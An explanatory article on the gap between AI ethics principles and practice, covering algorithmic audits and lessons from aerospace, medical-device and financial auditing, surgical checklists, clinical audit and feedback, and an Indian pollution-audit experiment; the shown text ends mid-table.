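# Algorithmic audits and the gap between AI ethics principles and practice

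## What is the gap between AI ethics principles and practice?

AI principles are an organisation's public statement of the values it wants its AI to reflect, such as fairness, safety or privacy. Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Sony all have a set, as do many governments and professional bodies. The gap between principles and practice is the difference between such a statement and what the organisation's staff and systems do. An organisation may build a system that falls short of its principles, or build one that meets them but keep no records that would convince outsiders. One proposed remedy for both problems is the algorithmic audit, a structured check of a system, process or organisation against stated criteria that ends in recorded findings.

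### The spread of AI principles

Most AI ethics principles date from the late 2010s. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

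The survey grouped the documents' contents under eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

Issuers agree less than these counts suggest. For transparency, some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose the use of data, the limitations of a system or the money invested in it. Few issuers defined responsibility, and different issuers assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or industry. Some demands also conflict, since larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias but are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits as a route to transparency,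 while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) compared sets of principles from November 2018 to May 2019, found a fragile consensus among them, and already described the gap between principles and practice as large.

### Mittelstadt's argument

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) also gives the number of initiatives as 84, citing the survey by Jobin and colleagues. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) attributes a lower figure, at least 63, to Mittelstadt. He starts from medicine because AI principles closely resemble the classic principles of medical ethics. The medical principles have some influence on what doctors do, and Mittelstadt asks where that influence comes from.

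Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas a company that develops AI owes its main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Doctors also inherit norms that their profession has revised over centuries, often after scandals. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of good work. Medicine has proven methods for putting principles into practice, including ethics committees, accreditation and precedents from difficult cases. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise, but the two large computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, can do little more than expel a member, who can still keep working.

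For audits, the most important part of the argument is that turning a principle into a norm, and the norm into a requirement for a particular system, takes a new value judgement at each stage. Fairness, for example, is what philosophers call an essentially contested concept. People can reasonably disagree about what it requires, and the disagreement surfaces only when somebody has to specify it. Consensus on the principle does not justify the later judgements, so dozens of documents in favour of fairness do not support any particular test of it.

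Mittelstadt's analogy with medicine is better at identifying what AI development lacks than at proving that AI development needs all of it, and he concedes that principles have not been a complete success in medicine either. He does not conclude that principles are useless. He cites a meta-analysis of research on codes of conduct, which found no discernible effect from simply having a code, but did find one where organisations embedded the code in their culture and actively enforced it. His remedies include documentation of models and datasets, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and independent ethical auditing.

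### An experiment with a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading a code of ethics changes what developers choose. The study asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others were told that the ACM's code of ethics was the backbone, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas, most of them drawn from programmers' posts on an online forum, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". One dilemma was whether to copy data to a personal drive to continue work at home or stay late at the office.

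On none of the 11 dilemmas did the two groups differ by a statistically significant margin, among students or among professionals.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, concluded from this experiment that codes have almost no effect, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Only 78 people saw the code and 90 did not, and the analysis split them further into students and professionals, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants reported what they would do in hypothetical cases, with no deadline or manager present. The control group had also been told that the company cared about ethics, so the comparison tests only the text of the code, not what a general appeal to ethics might do. Several earlier experiments outside software found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code in front of them, while others found no effect.

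Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an inspection. None of the nineteen said they would write software to evade tests, while students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues think this side result suggests that vivid cases may influence developers where a code of ethics does not.

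### How wide the gap is now

Companies have made progress on AI ethics since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that practitioners had become more aware of ethical issues, the work had become more professional, and toolkits and guidelines had spread, but training and organisational support lagged behind. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran a controlled experiment, so most of what researchers know about practice comes from practitioners' own accounts.

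Another approach is to read what companies publish. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to issue safety frameworks around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul. These frameworks set out how a company will identify, measure and contain catastrophic risks, and are far more detailed than the principles of the 2010s. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would reach 54%, so companies could make up a good part of the shortfall without solving open research problems. Seven of the 12 frameworks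 scored zero on the involvement of internal audit.

These percentages measure the wording of public documents against a benchmark that the researchers call aspirational. They cannot show what happens inside a company, which may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI had committed itself to sharing evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A capability threshold also earns points for being clear even if the company has set it too high to catch anything. The scores depend heavily on what is counted. Meta scores 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also takes account of other safety practices, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scorers' organisation, SaferAI, had also contributed to the framework that came third, from the company G42, and in February 2026 Anthropic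 replaced the version they assessed. A low score is good evidence that outsiders have little to hold a company to, but only weak evidence that the company behaves badly.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 reports that developers had published on releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. The grades covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. A 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail for a reader to interpret the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned working conditions. Detail on bias and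 environmental impact also declined over time. Meta, for instance, reported bias evaluations fully for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. The team also interviewed ten people at developers, one of whom said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

The grades measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is. A developer may also have run tests that it never published. The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably makes third parties look better than they are. The team searched for third-party studies topic by topic, so a study with nothing on a topic was unlikely to be included in the comparison, while a release report scored zero for every topic it left out. The decline in developers' own reporting is more informative because it does not depend on this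 comparison. Third parties cannot fully make up for that decline, since only the developer knows how much computing power it used or how many labellers it employed.

### Audits, evaluations and assessments

Suppose a vendor has fairness as one of its AI principles and sells software that ranks job applicants. The table applies the main terms to this product.

| Term | Meaning | In the case of the hiring tool |
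|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a model can do or tends to do | Engineers run past applications through the tool and count how many women and men reach the shortlist |
| Impact assessment | An open-ended inquiry, usually by the organisation itself, into whom a system may affect and how | Staff ask whether the tool could shut out people with disabilities, and whether ranking applicants this way is acceptable at all |
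| Audit | A structured check against stated criteria, which ends in recorded findings | An auditor compares the shortlisting figures, and the records of how staff produced them, with the vendor's written rule on fairness |
| Assurance | The degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion gives to people who cannot check for themselves | An employer decides how far to rely on the auditor's conclusion |
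| Internal (first-party) audit | An audit by employees of the organisation under audit | The vendor's own audit team does the work |
| Second-party audit | An audit by a contractor or customer of that organisation | A consultancy that the vendor pays does the work, or an employer that is about to buy the tool |
| Third-party audit | An audit by a body independent of that organisation, with or without its cooperation | A regulator does the work, or university researchers who send in fictitious applications |

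Papers disagree about what counts as an audit and who counts as a third party, and the disagreements have practical consequences. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reserve the term third-party audit for work by an independent body engaged for the purpose. They observe that investigations by journalists and academics, which exposed many of the worst failures, do not conventionally count as audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is even stricter. It requires the auditor to have formal access to the system and to reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, which would exclude the university researchers in the table. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies a consultancy paid under contract by the developer as a second party, and a third party as one with no such contract. Some consultancies' clients nevertheless call this paid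 work a third-party audit. An employer who sees that phrase on a vendor's website, or who needs the bias audit required by New York City's hiring law, would do well to ask who chose the auditor and who paid.

Evaluations are also easy to confuse with audits. Much of the third-party material that Reuel and colleagues collected consists of evaluations, which report results but do not hold the developer to a criterion.

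### From principle to remediation

Because formal standards are lacking, Raji, Smart and colleagues propose that a company's internal auditors use its own AI principles as the audit criteria. SMACTR, their framework for internal audits, is based on this idea. A principle needs a lot of work before it can serve as a criterion, and more before it changes a product. This work falls into five steps: principle, testable requirement, evidence, finding, and remediation. The sequence is a convenient way to locate where a given effort fails, and does not come from any standard or published framework.

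The vendor of the hiring tool starts from the principle that its AI should be fair. To turn this into a testable requirement, someone has to decide which groups the tool should be fair to, how to measure fairness, and how much is enough. The vendor might choose the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, and require at least 0.8. If the tool shortlists 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and the tool fails. If the vendor defined fairness as equal error rates, it would run a different test, and the tool might pass.

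*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much judgement this step takes. The researchers scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, but first had to break the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They decided, for example, that a company met the commitment to empower trust and safety teams if it publicly identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Even with these indicators, two scorers working independently agreed on only 363 of 480 judgements at first, largely because the original wording was so vague. The final scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%.

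Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024, so a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had published nothing. Telling the two apart requires evidence, which for the hiring tool means the shortlisting counts, the version of the model that produced them, and a note of who ran the test and when.

A finding is a recorded shortfall against the requirement, such as a ratio of 0.75 when the rule sets a minimum of 0.8. Without the rule, 0.75 is only an evaluation result. Remediation is the change that corrects the shortfall. The vendor might retrain the model, remove an input or withdraw the product, and then test again. An audit does not guarantee remediation. Raji, Xu and colleagues warn that companies may ignore the results or use them for publicity. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy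 across demographic groups, as measured by a method it credited to a civil liberties organisation, while legal objections to how it had gathered its photographs of faces went unanswered.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, reject the idea that principles come first and practice follows. They argue that people work out what a principle demands while handling particular data and users, so principles and practice shape each other. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field where ethical commitment is strong. Developers there may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. This seemingly technical choice determines whom the system flags. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot establish how often this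 happens in commercial companies, but it is a problem for auditors, who usually take the stated requirement as given. The same problem can arise with the hiring tool. If the vendor has defined a good applicant as one who resembles the people employers hired before, an impact ratio above 0.8 does not test that definition.

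## Why did aerospace, medicine and finance come to rely on auditable processes?

Aircraft makers, medical-device makers and publicly traded companies routinely set written requirements in advance, keep records of how they met them, let someone else examine those records, and fix the problems found. AI developers have little experience with this process. The other industries adopted it because of accidents, injuries and frauds, and because their products had become too complex for anyone to judge from the outside.

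### Aerospace

Early aircraft designers followed the fail-safe principle. They assumed that any single part could fail on any flight, however unlikely, and designed the aircraft so that the failure would not be catastrophic. Later aircraft had many more safety-critical systems, which interacted with each other. In 1982 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to attach probabilities to system failures. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the main aim was to stop the growing number of critical systems from making a catastrophic accident more likely.

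The FAA grades failures by their effect, as having no safety effect or as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure causes two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", so rare that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of that type.

The numerical target is less than one such failure per billion flight hours. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation magazine *Vertical*, derives this from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the objective equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for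 each. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each could just meet the target and the aircraft would still miss the overall objective by a factor of ten.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose the aircraft loses a vital function only if a main unit and its backup both fail, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the crew can confirm every hour that both are working, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, well within the target.

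This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. One leak could soak both units, and the FAA treats failures with a common cause as a single failure. The result also depends on somebody noticing when the backup fails. If nobody checks it for 1,000 hours, there is about a 1% chance that it has failed by the end of that time. The chance of losing the function in the next hour is then 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target.

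Hidden failures of this kind have contributed to accidents and incidents. Until 2024, US rules allowed the FAA to certify an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could together be catastrophic. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised criteria dating from 1970, requires manufacturers to limit that risk. A working group had recommended common criteria in 2010, but the European regulator did not adopt them until 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024.

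Failure rates are less useful for software, which does not wear out like a pump or a valve. In 1998 another working group warned that methods designed for conventional systems might not cover complex, software-based ones. The FAA and manufacturers therefore added development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation.

This work depends on traceability, the ability to follow each requirement to the design decision, test and result that address it, and back again. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires it in both directions. According to *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide from the software vendor Jama Software, tracing forward confirms that engineers have implemented and tested every requirement, and tracing backward exposes any code or test that no requirement justifies.

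The record can be a large table. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends a matrix that engineers fill in from left to right as the project advances, for example from requirement to high-level design, detailed design, code and test. An empty cell under "test" shows that a requirement hasn't been tested. When someone changes a requirement, engineers can use the same row to find the design, code and tests that may need to change with it.

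Aerospace designers also use checklists, which remind them of important questions and past failures. Raji and colleagues borrowed from all three industries for SMACTR, their framework for internal AI audits. They warn that people can work through a checklist blindly, and they advise against yes-or-no questions. "Describe how you assessed this risk" is harder to answer without thinking than "Have you assessed this risk?"

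### A worked example of FMEA

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a system can fail and deciding which to deal with first. The team starts by collecting known problems from technical literature and from the designers, engineers and managers who know the product. It records the effect of each possible failure and, in a common version of the method, scores the failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how hard it is to notice in time). The team then multiplies the three scores and gives priority to the failures with the highest results.

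The first row below concerns the heater that keeps ice out of an aircraft's airspeed sensor, and the second is for comparison. The scores in both rows are invented.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor heater fails and ice blocks the sensor | Pilots see a false airspeed | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Seat-back screen freezes | A passenger misses a film | 2 | 9 | 6 | 108 |

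The heater scores 9 × 3 × 4 = 108, the same as the screen, although no sensible engineer would give the two equal priority. Multiplying the scores treats a severity of 9 as three times as bad as a severity of 3, but the scores are only ranks, so a 9 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily three times as bad.

The occurrence score has the same problem. If each step on the scale means ten times as many failures, a heater that moves from 3 to 4 fails ten times as often, but its product rises by only a third, from 108 to 144. Adding a warning light that improves the detection score from 4 to 2 halves the original product from 108 to 54, although the heater fails just as often and a pilot who misses the light is in the same danger.

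A team can avoid the worst of these errors by dealing with the most severe failures first, whatever the product of their scores. Under the stricter fail-safe principle, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. FMEA also usually involves examining failures one at a time, so a team can miss combinations, such as the main unit and the unchecked backup both failing.

### Medical devices

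Until 1976, US companies could sell most medical devices without prior review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against dangerous or fraudulent devices, but generally only once they were on the market. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, went on sale in late 1970. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), reports by 1975 included at least 16 deaths, 25 miscarriages and many pelvic infections. Pacemakers had also failed, and some patients had developed dangerous eye infections after receiving artificial lenses. Congress responded by passing the Medical Device Amendments of 1976.

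The law divides devices into three classes by risk, from tongue depressors in Class I to deep brain implants in Class III. Most Class III devices need the FDA's approval before sale. Makers of most Class II devices only have to notify the FDA and show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

A product's class depends on its intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for. Raji and colleagues point out that a tongue depressor and a Popsicle stick differ mainly in their intended use, and that the same algorithm carries very different risks when it identifies tumours rather than cats.

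The FDA's first quality rule for medical devices, from 1978, covered manufacturing, packing, storage and installation. It did not cover design, and recalls exposed the omission. *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, analysed 1,635 recalls from 1983 to 1988, including 48 in the most serious class. The FDA then examined the causes of recalls over roughly the same years. Its *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* (1996) reports that about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls came from the design. Design also accounted for over 90% of device software failures, generally because the maker had not validated the software before routine production.

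A factory that followed the 1978 rule perfectly would still have reproduced such design faults in every unit. The percentages show where the faults arose but don't measure how many of them better procedures would have caught. They were still enough to lead the FDA to add design controls to the rule in 1996, which it began to enforce in 1998.

Design controls are documented procedures for each stage of development. For an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, the design input might be that the pump must deliver within 5% of the dose a nurse sets. The design output is the drawings and software that should achieve this. Colleagues review the design at planned points. Verification checks the output against the input, for instance by measuring the dose in a laboratory. Validation checks whether the pump suits its intended use, for instance whether nurses on a busy ward can set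 the right dose. The team then transfers the design to production and records any later changes.

The maker put the evidence from all these stages into a design history file, along with a risk assessment that had to be updated as new risks emerged. An inspector could ask for the test for the 5% requirement, its result, and every change made since.

A new version of the quality rule, in effect since 2 February 2026, changed these terms. It incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality management. The rule no longer uses the term "design history file", and according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), a "design and development file" holds the equivalent records. A "medical device file" replaces the device master record, which contained specifications and manufacturing procedures. Design controls now come under the standard's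 heading "design and development". Much of the AI audit literature, including SMACTR, still uses the old names.

The FDA describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar. The rule applies to finished devices of every class, with some exemptions, but its design requirements cover only Class II and Class III devices and a few Class I devices, including any automated with software. Under the *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), as published in the eCFR, the online code of US regulations, failure to comply still makes a device legally "adulterated", so a maker with inadequate procedures can break the law even if its device works.

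Two changes go beyond vocabulary. The new rule makes risk management an explicit part of the whole quality system, whereas the old one dealt with it explicitly under design validation. Inspectors can now also read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted from inspection. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), a set of answers to common questions, justifies this on the grounds that manufacturers already have to give such documents to other regulators. This access makes internal audits more useful to outsiders, but staff may write less frankly if they expect a regulator to read them.

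### Finance

When companies began to computerise their accounts in the 1950s, auditors went on working by hand. They audited "around the computer", checking the paper that went in against the printouts that came out and ignoring what happened in between. This works only if the paper is genuine. In 1973 it emerged that staff at the Equity Funding Corporation, an American seller of life insurance and investment funds, had filled its records with thousands of invented policies.

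Four years later Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which banned bribes to foreign officials and required companies with publicly traded shares to keep accurate books and maintain internal controls. An internal control is a routine that prevents or detects errors and leaves evidence that staff followed it. For example, a payment system might refuse to pay an invoice until a second employee approves it, and log both employees' names and the time.

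Controls let auditors check a sample of payments instead of every one, to see whether each has two names and was approved before the money left. Auditors also have to examine the system itself, since an employee who can edit the log can defeat the control. Raji and colleagues credit the Equity Funding scandal and the 1977 act with pushing companies to build controls throughout their accounting systems, which made direct audits of those systems more necessary.

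After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance directors to certify their companies' accounts, and management to report on whether internal controls over financial reporting worked. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for the auditors of public companies, inspect their work and discipline them. Finance needed such a body because its outside auditors are private firms paid by the companies they audit, whereas the FAA and the FDA are public agencies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

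Companies also employ internal auditors, who typically have unrestricted access to records, staff and outsourced work. They check whether the organisation has set goals, monitors progress towards them and keeps its main risks at an acceptable level. A settled method helps any auditor get findings accepted. Raji and colleagues cite international surveys of tax compliance in which a fixed, vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect the results.

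### What the three industries share

For all their differences, the arrangements in these industries have four elements in common.

| Element | Aerospace | Medical devices | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | Limits on the probability of each class of failure, and software requirements | Design inputs that reflect the intended use | Accounting standards and the company's own controls |
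| Records made at the time | Safety assessments, traces and test results | Design and development file | Ledgers, approvals and system logs |
| A checker apart from the maker | The FAA | FDA inspectors | Outside auditors, whom the PCAOB inspects |
| Power to withhold approval | The FAA can refuse to certify a new type of aircraft | The FDA can refuse to approve most Class III devices | Auditors can refuse to endorse the accounts |

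The elements depend on one another. A checker with no written requirement to apply can offer only an opinion, and a company can ignore the finding if the checker has no power to withhold approval. Records made at the time of a decision matter because people who reconstruct it after a failure know how it turned out and may have something to hide.

The power to withhold approval is weaker than it appears in the table. According to the Institute of Medicine, the 1976 law relied mainly on rules that the FDA enforces after a device goes on sale, and added prior approval only for a small group of products. The four elements also do not guarantee a good result, as the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 showed.

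### What carries over badly to AI

Makers of medical devices and aircraft have traditionally settled the requirements first, then designed, built and verified the product. They now combine this with agile methods, working in short cycles and revising their plans as they go, but they still document far more than most software companies. AI developers mostly work in fast cycles, so a system may change before the auditor's report is ready. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model or the software around it, or as users change their behavior. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. In the case of hidden aircraft failures, 14 years passed between recommendation and rule, a period that would cover many generations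 of AI models.

Traceability starts with a written requirement, which AI teams often do not have. Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors work with engineers to produce the missing documents. This helps, but a document written for the audit records what staff now remember or believe, so it lacks much of the value of a file kept throughout development. Intended use is also hard to define for a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to draft a letter and another to suggest a diagnosis.

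Even where the requirements exist, they usually can't be traced into the AI model itself. In ordinary software, a programmer can point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement. Training an AI model sets a vast number of numerical weights together, and usually nobody can say which weights correspond to which requirement. The origin of large datasets is often obscure as well. A requirement can still be traced to the choice of data, the training code, the tests and their results, but there is no equivalent of the backward check for unwanted behaviour.

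Small corrections are difficult for a related reason. A model mixes all its sources of data, so changing one of them can alter its behaviour anywhere. Engineers call this "Change Anything Change Everything". If the vendor of the hiring tool retrains it to shortlist more women, the new version may also treat older applicants differently, even though the vendor changed nothing related to age. An aircraft engineer can use the trace to find which tests to repeat, but the vendor would be wise to repeat them all.

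The same property makes it harder to calculate how much safety a backup adds. Two models trained on similar data may fail on the same input, so multiplying their failure rates could make the pair look far safer than it is.

Failure statistics for AI are also scarce. The aviation industry counts accidents per flight hour, and the FDA could study years of recalls before it wrote its design rule. An FMEA team that has to score how often an AI failure occurs may have little data, particularly for a new model or use. Some failures are hard to see as they happen. An applicant whom the tool rejects unfairly receives the same email as one it rejects fairly, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the groups. When Raji and colleagues proposed FMEA for AI in 2020, they knew of no one who had used it to examine ethical risks in AI products at production scale.

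Aviation software can be audited without failure rates because development assurance relies on evidence about how engineers did the work. AI developers can copy only part of this approach, because it depends heavily on line-by-line tracing, which a trained model does not allow. They can still record who chose the data and why, which version each test covered, and who approved the release.

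## Did auditing make those industries safer or more honest?

Proposals for AI audits often assume that audits worked elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, want AI developers to quickly adopt best practices from more mature industries. Aviation became far safer while regulators added requirements, but engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades. To isolate the effect of an audit, researchers need a comparison, ideally between similar hospitals, factories or companies with and without it.

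There are many such comparisons for clinical practice, fewer for company accounts and almost none for aviation. The most informative experiment was in pollution control, which is not one of the industries SMACTR borrows from.

### Surgical checklists

A checklist is an internal control rather than an audit, but auditors who examine a process usually check whether the organisation has such controls and whether staff follow them. A clean audit of a control therefore has little value if the control itself has no effect.

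In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, which researchers condensed into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room, and confirms the items aloud. The items include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, known allergies, recent antibiotics, and a count of needles and sponges.

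*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share who had a major complication in hospital fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died there from 1.5% to 0.8%.

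The study had no control group. The hospitals' managers had agreed to support the project, and the researchers told each local team where its existing practice fell short, so the checklist was not the only thing that changed. Staff also knew about the study, and people often perform better when they know they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). The results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but this doesn't rule out the effect, because the teams knew about the study either way.

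Figures for individual hospitals give some idea of how the checklist may have worked. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, which could plausibly explain why surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, even though for 94% of patients, both before and after the checklist was introduced, staff took all six safety steps that the researchers tracked. Better teamwork, the Hawthorne effect or chance could explain that drop.

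Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used it, which let researchers examine its effects in routine use. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the checklist was introduced, with over 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three.

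The checklist could well have had a modest benefit, even though the result was not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which rules out a benefit as large as the earlier study's. The lower risk of Ontario's patients does not explain the difference between the studies. About 61% of them had day surgery, compared with 10% in the eight hospitals, but even among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was also not significant.

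Perhaps staff did not really use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but they measured this themselves, typically by asking a nurse to record whether the team had completed it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklists were complete, although staff may have been more likely to skip steps with the sickest patients.

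In an article published by Longwoods, people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions, and feared that the study would harm patients. They had worked hard for the checklist, so they were not impartial, but a later trial gives them some support. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

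The checklist probably reduces complications when teams use it properly. Ontario, however, tested a requirement that hospitals report using it. Reported use was nearly perfect, but there was little measurable benefit. An auditor who checked only those reports would have passed almost every hospital.

### Audit and feedback to clinicians

In health care, "audit and feedback" means measuring how well clinicians follow a professional standard and telling them the result. An auditor might count how many of a doctor's patients with a certain condition receive the recommended drug, then show the doctor that number alongside colleagues' numbers.

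Researchers have tested clinical audit more thoroughly than any other kind. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the latest version of a long-running review, covers 292 randomised trials. In the trials that compared audit and feedback with a control group, the median gain in the share of cases handled as recommended was 2.7 percentage points. About a quarter of the results showed no gain, and another quarter showed 8.6 points or more. When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points. If 60 of a doctor's 100 patients were receiving the recommended drug, a gain of that size would raise the number to about 66.

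Gains were larger where clinicians had more room for improvement. They were also larger when the feedback:

- concerned the individual and not the team;
- set a comparison with the best performers or a benchmark;
- came through a respected colleague whom the recipient already knew;
- included a specific plan for doing better.

Comparing performance with the average of all peers made no significant difference. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains, which surprised the reviewers. These patterns come mostly from comparisons between trials that differed in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than the average gain.

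The reviewers rated 39% of the trials as having a high risk of bias, and many combined feedback with training or reminders, which can add to the gain. The trials also measured what clinicians did rather than whether their patients became healthier. Most doctors who learn they are prescribing the wrong drug have little reason to continue, but a company that learns from an audit that its most profitable product is unfair has a strong reason to leave it unchanged.

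### Pollution audits in Gujarat

This conflict arose in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting plants have had to submit an annual audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The safeguards were strict on paper, including limits on how long an auditor could serve one plant and the loss of a licence for false reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, often for less than the samples cost to take.

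The regulator worked with four economists to test a different system. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to the new system, which had four parts.

| Part | Usual system | New system | Intended effect |
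|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant hired one | The researchers assigned one at random | Plants could not shop for a lenient auditor |
| Fee | The plant paid about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees | The fee covered the work and did not depend on the result |
| Rechecks | The regulator did little checking | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced | Auditors risked exposure if they invented figures |
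| Bonus | None | In the second year auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, according to how well their readings matched the rechecks | Accuracy paid better than leniency |

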